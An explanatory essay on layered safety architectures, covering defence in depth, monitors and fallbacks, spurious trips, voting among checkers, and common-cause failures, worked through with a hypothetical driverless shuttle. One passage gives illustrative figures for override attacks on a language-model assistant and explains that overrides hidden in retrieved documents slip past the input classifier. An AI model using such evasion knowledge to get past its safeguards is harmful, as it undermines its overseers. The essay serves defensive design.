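# Layered safety architectures for systems with AI components, and what they cost in availability

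## Safety layers, fallbacks and the two ways a layer can fail

In a layered safety architecture, a capable but fallible system does the useful work, and other, usually simpler, systems are there to limit the harm when it errs. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, power grids and aircraft have had such architectures for decades. Engineers now also build them around artificial intelligence (AI), because nobody can yet show by inspection that a large learned model will behave acceptably in every situation. An added layer can fail in two ways. It can fail to act when there is a hazard, or it can act when there is none, which makes the service unavailable unnecessarily.

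### The parts of a layered system

A hypothetical small driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital, on a fixed route with one level crossing over the railway. Its AI driver is a learned model that turns camera images into steering and speed. This is the primary, the component that does the useful work. An obstacle checker, which is a short conventional program with its own laser scanner, runs alongside it. The checker computes the shuttle's stopping distance and looks for anything solid within it.

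The checker is a safety layer, any component whose job is to prevent or limit harm when the primary errs. More specifically, it is a monitor, a safety layer that watches inputs, outputs or system state and decides whether to intervene. When it intervenes, control passes from the AI driver to a fallback, a simpler function held in reserve. The shuttle's fallback is a controlled stop, in which it brakes steadily in lane with its hazard lights on. Other systems fall back on a backup controller or, in a chatbot service, on a weaker model that answers in place of the stronger one.

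### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means stacking several successive protections so that no single failure leads to harm. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of trenches and strong points behind the front line. During the Second World War, operators of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, a backup shutdown system and a backup to that. The last of these would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives, an early and extreme example of a safety layer that shuts down the whole service when it acts.

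In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, described the idea in a form that later regulators kept. Its staff study of major reactor accidents, WASH-740, argued that even if a reactor core were destroyed, the public would be safe "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016). The term "defense in depth" seems to date from 1958, again at Hanford, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that people had not always used or defined the term consistently. The NRC's own definition, in *Defense-in-depth*, calls for independent and redundant layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

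*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of defence. Early practice had three: conservative design, control of operation, and engineered safety features. Research on severe accidents, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, led the industry to add accident management inside the plant and emergency response outside it. Each level after the first comes into play if the one before it fails. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the shuttle.

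| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Main means | Counterpart in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | A low speed limit, a surveyed route, well-kept brakes |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation, detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Automatic slowing when the wheels slip or a camera is dirty |
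| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | The obstacle checker and the controlled stop |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | A soft front end, a remote attendant who can cut the power |
| 5 | Mitigate the effects of a large release | Off-site emergency response | Ambulance and road closure |

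In shorter words, the levels run from prevention through control and protection to mitigation, which covers the last two.

Not all levels of defence reduce availability. The IAEA group wanted design margins at level 1 that keep calls on levels 2 and 3 to a minimum. At level 2 it listed devices, such as relief valves and automatic limits on reactor power, that correct a drift before the plant reaches its protection limits. The group noted that such prevention protects the plant's productive capacity as well as the public. Safety and service conflict most at level 3, where the protective action is often to stop. Service can also be lost without any layer intervening, because the group ruled that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation when one of them is missing. A shuttle run on that rule stays in the depot when its laser scanner is dead, even if the AI driver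 is working perfectly.

Multiple layers of protection help much less if they fail together. In a common-mode failure, several layers fail through a shared cause or weakness. For example, a flood can both start an accident and disable the equipment needed to handle it. Designers respond by physically separating the layers and by adding diversity, which means deliberately varying the layers' design, data, sensors or principle so that they fail on different occasions. The IAEA safety glossary gives the example of a protective action that either a pressure limit or a temperature limit can trigger. The shuttle has some diversity because its checker uses a laser and its driver uses cameras, but thick fog could defeat both.

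In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. According to Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, that bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last, a low-voltage switch, held. Ee and colleagues conclude that a handful of layers may be too few for such a system. The case supports at least as well the conclusion that the layers were not independent enough, since one accident removed three of the four. Nuclear advisers have a similar worry from their own experience. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), they kept the five levels of defence but called for stronger independence and diversity in how plants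 implement them.

The psychologist James Reason proposed the popular Swiss cheese model, in which each barrier is a slice whose holes open and close at random, and harm follows when the holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes this alignment as a matter of chance, so the model leaves out a single event, such as a flood, that opens holes in several slices at once.

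### Missed demands and spurious activations

A demand is an occasion when a safety layer should act. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the event is a demand on the obstacle checker only if the AI driver fails to brake in time. The demands on a layer therefore depend on the primary, and a better primary leaves fewer of them, though not necessarily easier ones.

If the AI driver carries on and the checker also does nothing, the checker has missed a demand, which is a failure of omission. A layer's probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, so a layer that misses one demand in a hundred has a pfd of 0.01. A failure of commission is an intervention when none was needed, as when the scanner picks up steam from a drain and the shuttle brakes. Engineers also call this a spurious activation, a spurious trip or a false alarm.

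With a given sensor, the designer of the checker can usually reduce missed hazards only by accepting more unnecessary stops, and vice versa. A checker that stops for anything larger than a fist will detect a toddler half hidden by a kerb, but it will also stop for pigeons. If the designer raises the limit to the size of a dog, the checker will ignore pigeons but may miss the toddler. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but the designer still has to choose a limit.

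Spurious activations matter because they reduce availability, the share of time, or of requests, for which the primary delivers its service. Suppose that after each stop the shuttle stands still until a remote attendant has looked through its cameras and released it. The minutes lost are the availability cost, meaning the service lost because a safety layer intervened, whether or not the intervention was justified. Some studies define the term with their own formula, and their figures follow that formula.

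Safety engineers have not given the two errors equal attention. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. Yet neither it nor the more general IEC 61508 gives a formula for that rate, as Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, so designers have no standard way to calculate a figure they are required to specify. Ye also describes safety engineers as often preoccupied with pfd and unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate, though this is one consultant's impression and not a survey finding.

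### When lost service is itself a hazard

An unnecessary stop can endanger passengers as well as waste time and money, so designers can't simply make an obstacle checker very sensitive and accept the extra stops. For example, a shuttle that brakes for a pigeon and stops on a level crossing puts its passengers at risk of being hit by a train, even though the checker worked exactly as specified.

The same problem occurs in less dramatic forms in process plants. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists stress on components and hazards during restoration as effects of spurious trips, alongside lost production. Ye adds that each spurious trip sends people to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make mistakes, and that frequent trips erode operators' trust until they bypass the safety function,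 temporarily or permanently. While it is bypassed, the layer misses every demand. In the shuttle example, an attendant who has released the shuttle forty times after stops for steam and pigeons may release it the next time without looking. These are engineers' reasons, not measurements, so operating records are needed to show how often operators bypass a layer.

Fail-safe design can increase the number of stops. In a fail-safe layer, the layer's own faults, such as a cut cable or a lost signal, cause a stop instead of going unnoticed. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that such a design may be prone to spurious activation, and that the designer has to aim for operation that is stable as well as safe. Stops may also lead people to choose more dangerous alternatives. If the hospital's visitors give up on an unreliable shuttle and walk along an unlit road, the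 accidents on that road will not appear in the shuttle's figures.

### Systems with and without an easy safe state

How much a spurious activation matters for safety depends on the state the fallback puts the system in. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing harm. A power reactor can reach one fairly easily. The protection system inserts the control rods, the chain reaction stops, and the main loss from a needless shutdown is electricity. However, the fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so it still has to be cooled.

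An aircraft in flight has no comparable state because it cannot stop where it is. A monitor that switches off a flight computer or an engine has to leave the crew with an aircraft that still flies. When stopping a function would itself be dangerous, the system has to continue it after a fault, and engineers call a system that can do this fail-operational. This requirement is much harder to meet because the fallback has to do a good part of the primary's job, perhaps for hours, so it cannot be as simple as a brake. A spurious handover also exposes everyone on board to whatever faults the fallback has.

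The shuttle falls between the two, and exactly where depends on the part of the route it is on. On most of the road, a controlled stop reaches a safe state within seconds. Stopping on the level crossing or across the entrance to the ambulance bay is not safe, so the right fallback there would be to drive clear and then stop. That requires some ability to see and steer just when the AI driver is suspected of being faulty. The right fallback for a chatbot also depends on the situation. Declining to answer is harmless in most conversations but may be harmful when someone is asking what to do about an overdose.

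### Three places for AI in the architecture

In the shuttle described so far, the primary is an AI driver and the checker above it is conventional. Engineers can therefore write down the checker's rule, read its code and test it at the limits, even if the AI driver is opaque. But the rule covers only what its designers thought of. The checker looks for solid objects, so it would not detect that the AI driver had misread a police officer's signal or was driving on the wrong side of an empty road.

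AI can also be the monitor. Suppose the operator replaces the AI driver with a simple program that follows a painted line, and adds a learned vision model that triggers the stop when it detects a pedestrian. The primary is now predictable, but the pfd and the rate of spurious activations depend on the vision model, whose errors may cluster on kinds of scene that were rare in its training data. Engineers have to estimate both figures from trials because they cannot calculate them from the design.

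In the remaining arrangement, both the primary system and its monitor are learned models. A learned monitor may oversee a learned driver, or a second model trained to detect dangerous content may check a language model's questions and answers. A learned monitor can recognise things that no one could put into a short rule, such as an officer's gesture or a disguised request for a weapon recipe. But if the two models learned from similar data, they may fail in the same situations. Ee and colleagues recommend defence in depth to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. They argue that these systems, like reactors and aircraft, are very complex, can fail with serious consequences, and leave people uncertain about what may go wrong. Their definition of defence in depth includes company governance and checks during development as well as monitors on a running system. The comparison with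 reactors and aircraft supports using layers, but it does not show how well any particular layer works when both it and the primary are learned models.

To run the shuttle on public roads, an operator has to answer that question in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence for such arguments is uneven. Probability theory gives the consequences of assumed error rates and of layers failing separately or together, and design analyses give the consequences of the rules for handing control to a fallback and back. Experiments on software, machine-learned perception and language-model safeguards measure both kinds of error directly, but mostly on test cases that the experimenters chose. Operating records and accident reports cover real demands, including those nobody planned for, but they are most extensive for reactors,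 process plants and aircraft, and much sparser for systems in which the primary is an AI.

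## Theory of how added layers change missed hazards and false alarms

We can use invented figures for the shuttle to work out how much safety a layer adds and how much service it takes away. Suppose the AI driver mishandles a hazard on 1 trip in 10,000. The obstacle checker misses 5% of those hazards (a pfd of 0.05) and stops the shuttle needlessly on 1 trip in 200. Each trip takes 20 minutes, and each stop adds another 20 before the remote attendant releases the shuttle.

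### One checker and the base rate

In a million trips, the AI driver mishandles 100 hazards. The checker catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also makes about 5,000 needless stops, which are about 98% of all its stops. This happens because the base rate, the share of trips with anything for the checker to catch, is low. Trips with nothing to catch outnumber the others by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more stops than the hazards do. For half of the stops to be genuine, the checker would have to stop needlessly on only about 1 trip in 10,500.

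The lost time looks much less serious. Five thousand stops of 20 minutes total 100,000 minutes, or 0.5% of the 20 million minutes of trip time. Passengers would hardly notice that, but the attendant deals with about 53 false alarms for every real one.

Now suppose that the AI driver becomes ten times better and mishandles 10 hazards per million trips. The same checker misses 0.5 of them instead of 5, but it still makes about 5,000 needless stops, which are now 99.8% of all its stops. The share of needless stops is therefore a poor measure of a checker's quality, because it depends as much on the system it checks as on the checker itself.

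### Voting among several checkers

The designer can add more checkers of the same kind and choose how many must raise an alarm before the shuttle stops. For now, we assume that the checkers err independently, so an error by one does not change how likely another is to err.

If either of two checkers can stop the shuttle, a hazard gets through only when both miss it. This has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which leaves 0.25 missed hazards per million trips. A hazard-free trip runs without interruption only if neither checker raises an alarm, with probability 0.995 × 0.995, so there are about 9,970 needless stops per million trips. If both checkers must agree before the shuttle stops, they catch a hazard only when both detect it, with probability 0.95 × 0.95. As a result, 9.75 hazards per million trips get through, nearly twice as many as with one checker, while needless stops fall to 0.005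 × 0.005 of trips, or 25 per million.

With three checkers, the designer can require any two to agree before the system stops. A hazard then gets through if exactly two checkers miss it (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) or all three do (0.05³), which gives about 0.73 missed hazards per million trips. The same calculation with the false-alarm rate of 0.005 in place of 0.05 gives about 75 needless stops per million trips.

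| Rule for stopping | Missed hazards per million trips | Needless stops per million trips | Trip time lost to needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Either of two | 0.25 | 9,970 | 1.0% |
| Both of two | 9.75 | 25 | 0.0025% |
| Any of three | 0.0125 | 14,920 | 1.5% |
| Two of three | 0.73 | 75 | 0.0075% |

In general, let each of n checkers miss a hazard with probability m and raise a false alarm with probability f, and let the shuttle stop when at least k of them raise an alarm. A hazard gets through when at least n − k + 1 checkers miss it, and a needless stop occurs when at least k raise a false alarm. Writing C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j checkers out of n:

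- Probability of a missed demand = sum of C(n, j) mʲ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from n − k + 1 to n
- Probability of a needless stop = sum of C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, that a k-out-of-n system for safety is an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n system for avoiding spurious trips. It tolerates n − k checkers that fail to respond and k − 1 that raise a false alarm. These two numbers add up to n − 1, so each extra checker lets the system tolerate one more error, and the designer decides which kind. A system with two checkers can tolerate only one kind of error, so either two-checker rule makes the other kind more likely than it is with a single checker. A system with three checkers can tolerate one error of each kind.

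If any checker can stop the shuttle, each added checker catches fewer new hazards than the one before it but adds about as many needless stops. The first checker causes about 53 needless stops for every hazard it catches. The second adds nearly 5,000 needless stops and catches only 4.75 more hazards, or about 1,050 needless stops per additional hazard. The third adds about 21,000 needless stops per additional hazard.

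### Different monitors in a chain

Many systems stack monitors of different kinds and let any one of them intervene. Monitor i misses a demand with probability mᵢ and raises a false alarm with probability fᵢ. If the monitors' errors are independent, the stack misses a demand with probability ∏mᵢ, the product of the separate miss rates. It intervenes needlessly with probability 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ), which is close to the sum of the separate false-alarm rates when those rates are small. Twenty monitors with the same false-alarm rate as the shuttle's checker would needlessly stop 9.5% of trips.

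*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this arithmetic to attacks that try to override a language-model assistant's instructions, using illustrative figures. If the user types the override, it gets past the model's own refusals 40% of the time, a classifier on the input 30% of the time and a filter on the output 50% of the time, so it gets past all three 6% of the time. If the override is hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, it gets past all three 42% of the time, mainly because the input classifier never receives the document. The input classifier and output filter together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. These false alarms affect every kind of request, while the two layers help only against attacks that they are in a position to detect.

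Measured results can be much less favourable than this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) added several kinds of monitor to a vision system for landing aircraft, and together they rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3.

The false-alarm formula also applies to a single monitor that decides many times. A checker that scans the road ten times a second makes 12,000 decisions on a 20-minute trip. If the scans were independent, it could raise a false alarm on only 1 scan in 2.4 million to keep needless stops to 1 trip in 200. Successive scans of the same street are far from independent, so the real requirement is less strict, but the risk of a needless stop still grows with the length of the trip.

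*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found large differences between monitors under such a rule. The study used language models to look for errors in step-by-step reasoning. In one condition, the monitor gave a verdict after every step, and a single alarm rejected the whole chain. The weakest monitor passed only 18% of the sound chains, and the strongest passed 97%. The monitors missed 42% of flawed chains in this condition and 38% when they read each chain whole, even though more chances to raise an alarm should reduce misses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of deciding repeatedly, because the stepwise test also hid the later steps and the conclusion from the monitors.

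### Spurious trip rate and availability

A refinery runs continuously, so its engineers count spurious trips per hour or per year instead of per journey. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three events. In a spurious operation, a single element acts without a demand, such as a sensor raising a false alarm. In a spurious trip, the whole safety function acts, and in a spurious shutdown, the process stops. Under a two-out-of-three rule, a false alarm from one sensor is a spurious operation but does not cause a spurious trip.

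Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the spurious trip rate from internal faults that make an element act, dangerous faults that the system detects and responds to by stopping, and false demands. False demands on a fire detector include sunlight misread as fire and real flames from welding. Their formula for false demands multiplies the rate of such events by the probability that the safety function responds. It includes no benefit from voting, because three detectors of the same type all receive the same sunlight. This greatly weakens the case for voting in the shuttle. If 4,000 of its 5,000 needless stops come from steam and pigeons that every identical laser would detect, a two-out-of-three rule leaves about 4,000 needless stops, rather than the 75 expected if the lasers' false alarms were independent.

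The long-run availability follows from the trip rate and the time needed to restore service. Let s be the rate of spurious trips while the system is running, and R the average restoration time. On average the system runs for a time 1/s, trips, and then stands still for R. The share of time in which it runs is

availability = (1/s) / (1/s + R) = 1 / (1 + sR).

The shuttle stops needlessly once in 200 trips, or 4,000 minutes of running. Each stop lasts 20 minutes, so its availability is 4,000/4,020, or 99.5%. A hypothetical plant that shuts down once every two years and needs three days to restart has nearly the same availability, 99.6%.

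The formula depends only on the product sR, so halving the restoration time improves availability as much as halving the trip rate. It also leaves the pfd unchanged, provided that the attendant still looks before releasing the shuttle. The average does not show how the stops are distributed over time. If they occur at random at a constant rate, as Lundteigen and Rausand often assume, the probability of no stops in a period t is e⁻ˢᵗ. A shuttle that runs for 14 hours a day would have at least one needless stop on about 19% of days.

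This formula leaves out service lost while engineers repair the safety layer. The Norwegian oil industry calculates the reliability of safety systems with the PDS method, which includes that loss (Lundteigen, 2007). The method calculates production lost to spurious activations and repair stops separately from the safety function's inability to act on demand.

Engineers disagree on how to classify a spurious trip. IEC 61508 counts it as a safe failure, on the view that it puts the equipment into a safe state. OREDA, an oil-industry database of equipment failures, counts it as critical because it interrupts production. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example where the label "safe" is plainly wrong, an airbag that inflates while someone is driving.

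### Common causes and the beta factor

Identical checkers do not err independently, because they share a design, a supplier and a maintenance crew, and mud may cover all their lasers at once. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for this. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures have a shared cause that makes the redundant components fail together. The component's failure rate λ is then the sum of a shared part, βλ, and an independent part, (1 − β)λ.

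The same split applies to the shuttle's errors. If each checker misses a hazard with probability m, the probability that two checkers both miss it is about βm + ((1 − β)m)². With m = 0.05 and β = 10%, this is about 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, which gives 0.70 missed hazards per million trips, compared with 0.25 if the misses were independent. The table uses the same β for misses and false alarms.

| Rule for stopping | Missed, β = 0 | Missed, β = 5% | Missed, β = 10% | Needless stops, β = 0 | Needless stops, β = 5% | Needless stops, β = 10% |
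|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 9,970 | 9,730 | 9,480 |
| Both of two | 9.75 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 25 | 270 | 520 |
| Two of three | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 75 | 320 | 560 |

The chance that identical checkers all miss a hazard never falls below βm, however many the designer adds. Redundancy can therefore reduce missed hazards by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 for a β of 5% and 10 for a β of 10%. Shared failures start to dominate once β exceeds the component's own error rate, so the shuttle's voting loses much more of its benefit for false alarms, which are rare, than for misses. With two-out-of-three voting, a β of 10% means that needless stops fall 9-fold instead of 67-fold, and missed hazards fall 5-fold instead of about 7-fold.

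Shared causes can also make false alarms rarer. If either of two checkers can stop the shuttle, needless stops fall slightly as β rises. Lundteigen and Rausand call a similar result for three components "slightly odd", but it follows from the model, because a shared fault that triggers three checkers causes one stop, whereas three separate faults would cause three.

Real equipment has lower error rates than the shuttle's checker, so β matters even more. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives a rate of 1.9 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for level transmitters, the sensors that measure how full a tank is, based mostly on data from Norwegian oil and gas installations. If engineers test a transmitter once a year, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average, which gives a pfd of about 0.0083. If two transmitters fail independently and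 either can trigger the shutdown, the chance that both have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test. It averages about 0.00009 over the year, a 90-fold improvement. With the handbook's β of 10%, the average is about 0.0009, only a 9-fold improvement.

The effect of β on spurious trips is larger still. The same transmitters have 4.2 safe failures per million hours. If every safe failure causes a spurious trip, the plant trips about once in 27 years with a single transmitter, and about once in 14 years with a pair in which either can trip it. When a trip requires two out of three transmitters and repairs take a day, spurious trips occur about once in 45,000 years if failures are independent, but about once in 270 years if β is 10%.

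Everything then depends on how well engineers know β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations and sorted the failures into independent and common-cause ones. Their suggested betas were two to four times those in the industry's 2013 handbook:

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β in 2013 handbook | β suggested in 2015 |
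|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The counts are small and differ widely between installations, some of which had no common-cause events for certain equipment. Still, Hauge and colleagues conclude from the higher values that earlier calculations for redundant systems were too optimistic.

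Hauge and colleagues also describe a case that a general β represents poorly. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. All of them used the same hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. The researchers recommend modeling a shared component like this as a separate source of failure.

The simplest form of the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. Ottermo and colleagues relax this by multiplying β by a factor for each voting rule, 0.5 if any of three components can act and 2.0 if two of three must agree. Both factors follow if half of the shared failures of any pair also disable the third component. Failures of all three then contribute 0.5β, and failures of exactly two contribute 0.5β for each of the three pairs, for a total of 2β. For the shuttle with a β of 10%, shared causes alone would then make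 the two-out-of-three rule miss 1.0 hazards per million trips, twice as many as in the simplest model.

A β estimated from missed demands may be wrong for false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. For the shuttle, mud on the lasers causes misses and steam causes false alarms, so each type of error needs its own β. These β values come from valves, detectors and transmitters, so none of them covers learned monitors. The model also treats all demands alike, although some hazards are harder than others for every checker to detect.

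### Choosing the threshold

So far each checker has had fixed error rates, but its designer can trade one for the other. Suppose that the checker gives every trip a danger score and stops the shuttle if the score exceeds a threshold t. Raising t increases the miss rate m(t) and reduces the false-alarm rate f(t). Let p be the base rate of demands, M the cost of a missed hazard and S the cost of a needless stop. The expected cost per trip is

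p · M · m(t) + (1 − p) · S · f(t).

At the best threshold, a small increase in t adds as much cost in missed hazards as it saves in needless stops. If h(t) is how densely the scores of hazardous trips cluster around t, and g(t) is the same density for harmless trips, the condition is

h(t) / g(t) = (1 − p) · S / (p · M).

The left side measures how strongly a score of t points to a hazard. The rarer hazards are and the worse a needless stop is, the stronger the evidence must be before the shuttle stops. Equivalently, the shuttle should stop whenever the probability of a hazard, given the score, exceeds S / (S + M). If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the shuttle should stop when that probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

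To calculate the error rates, we assume that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless trips and one for hazardous trips, spaced so that the original threshold gives the checker's original error rates. The best settings for a single checker are then as follows.

| Cost of a missed hazard, in needless stops | Missed hazards per million trips | Needless stops per million trips |
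|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 59,000 |

The original setting is optimal only if a missed hazard is about 1,400 times as bad as a needless stop. Any threshold implies a ratio of this kind, though the designer may never have considered it.

The base rate also affects the result. If the AI driver in the middle row becomes ten times better, the best threshold rises and the checker misses 5.9% of demands instead of 1.7%. Missed hazards therefore fall only threefold, from 1.7 to about 0.6 per million trips, and the rest of the benefit is fewer needless stops. A designer who minimises cost weakens the checker as the AI driver improves, which is risky if the improvement is smaller than the tests suggested.

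In this example, adding a second checker reduces missed hazards more than lowering the threshold of a single checker, for the same number of needless stops. A single checker that makes as many needless stops as the either-of-two rule misses 2.9 hazards per million trips. Two checkers miss 0.25 per million if they are independent and 0.70 with a β of 10%, because the second checker supplies new evidence.

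### When no one can price a catastrophe

The calculation needs a weight for a missed hazard relative to lost service, and one can object that no such weight exists. A collision with a train may kill everyone on board, and many people reject any exchange rate between those deaths and minutes of delay. Adding the two together also hides the fact that passengers bear the risk while the operator bears most of the cost of lost service. The weight is the hardest figure to defend, yet the result depends heavily on it, since a hundredfold change moves the number of needless stops from 4,000 to 59,000. Making the weight infinite does not help, because the shuttle would then stop at any probability above zero and never leave the station.

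A common approach is to fix a limit on the risk and then maximise availability under that limit. Suppose a regulator allows one missed hazard per million trips. A single checker meets this limit if its designer lowers the threshold until it misses only 1% of demands, but this causes about 29,000 needless stops. A two-out-of-three vote at the original threshold gives 0.73 missed hazards and 75 needless stops if the checkers are independent. The vote still meets the limit with a β of 5% but exceeds it with a β of 10%. The designer then has to adjust the checkers' thresholds or switch to the either-of-two rule, which causes 9,480 needless stops.

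The limit still implies a trade-off between missed hazards and needless stops. For the single checker, one missed hazard per million trips is the best choice only if a missed hazard is as bad as about 25,000 needless stops. But with a limit, someone with the authority to decide has chosen the level of risk openly, and engineers can check whether the shuttle meets it. I think this is a good reason to prefer a limit, although it gives the designer no incentive to reduce risk further, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

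The limit should also cover the harm that stops cause. Suppose 1 needless stop in 100,000 ends in a collision, for instance because the shuttle halts on the level crossing. Lowering the threshold then prevents some accidents but causes others. For the single checker, no setting brings the total below about 0.98 accidents per million trips, so it could not meet a limit of 0.5, however much lost service the operator was willing to accept.

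Language-model monitors can use the same approach. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) take a safety score from a second model and raise an alarm the first time it falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled examples to keep a chosen error rate under a limit. Their main experiments limit false alarms and measure how many unsafe outputs the monitor catches. A safety limit would instead apply to missed detections, which the method can also handle. The false-alarm rate mostly stayed within its limit, while the rate of missed detections depended on the quality of the score. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a monitor using scores from a purpose-built checking model caught over 90% of flawed solutions to mathematics problems, while one using the answering model's own confidence caught around half.

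Such a guarantee requires examples of the event it limits. The simpler version of the method treats n labelled examples with no errors as an error rate of 1/(n + 1). To support a miss rate of 1%, the shuttle's operator would therefore need at least 99 recorded demands, which would take about a million trips to occur naturally. Staged hazards are quicker to collect, but the guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in service.

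When that condition fails, a threshold can produce far more false alarms than intended. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots controlled by learned models, one monitor had a threshold set for 5% false alarms and produced 26.5% in use. Another produced only 2.3%, but by the study's estimate its interventions still caused more losses than they prevented. Timing partly explains this, because an alarm that comes too late for a stop to help is in effect a missed demand, even if the monitor's score was right.

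## Theory of why different layers still fail together

The beta-factor model quantifies shared failures but does not explain why layers with no parts in common would have them. If two firms that never communicate each write an obstacle-checking program for the shuttle's laser scanner, both programs may still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are hard for almost any program to detect. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, NASA, 1985) expresses this idea as a probability model. The model implies that keeping development teams strictly separate does not make their programs fail independently.

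### Hard demands and easy demands

The model treats both the demand the system receives and the program its developers write as random. The program is drawn from an imagined pool of all the programs that comparable teams might have written to the same specification. Nobody could list this pool, but it gives separate development an exact meaning, which is that two programs are drawn independently. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the share of programs in the pool that fail on it.

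On any one demand, two separately drawn programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so for that demand their failures are independent. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the pfd is an average over all of them. A single program has a pfd equal to the average difficulty, E[θ]. Two programs both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of the squared difficulty, which a standard identity splits into two terms:

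probability that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

(E[θ])² is the product of the two pfds, which would be the probability that both programs fail on a demand if they failed independently. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty across demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of the hazards that the shuttle's AI driver mishandles are easy, and that 1% of the programs in the pool miss any given one. The other 10% are people in dark clothing, which reflects little laser light, and 41% of the programs miss any given one of them. The average pfd is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%, as before. The probability that two checkers from the pool both miss a hazard is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

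A miss by one checker is evidence that the hazard is hard to detect. In this example, 82% of a checker's misses involve dark clothing, so once the first checker has missed, the second misses with probability 34% rather than 5%.

| Rule for stopping | Missed hazards per million trips if checkers err independently | Missed hazards per million trips if 10% of hazards are hard |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5 | 5 |
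| Either of two | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Both of two | 9.75 | 8.3 |
| Any of three | 0.0125 | 0.69 |
| Two of three | 0.73 | 3.7 |

The two-out-of-three rule is affected most in practical terms, because it now misses almost three quarters as many hazards as a single checker. The beta-factor model would match the either-of-two figure only with a β of about 31%, well above any value Hauge and colleagues suggested. Extra checkers keep reducing misses, whereas in the simplest beta-factor model they eventually stop helping. But each one cuts misses only to about 41% of their previous level, because nearly all the remaining hazards are hard ones.

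Reducing misses on the easy hazards hardly helps the pair. If the developers eliminated all of these misses, each checker's pfd would fall from 5% to 4.1%, but the pair would still miss 1.68% of hazards. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) objected to a fixed β because β could rise as the components improve, since work on them might leave their shared failures untouched. He found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

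Littlewood also describes a similar model for hardware, published by Hughes in 1987, in which the operating environment takes the place of the demand. For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough on its own. If one environment in ten makes every such pump fail and the others make none fail, the pair fails 10% of the time, as often as a single pump would.

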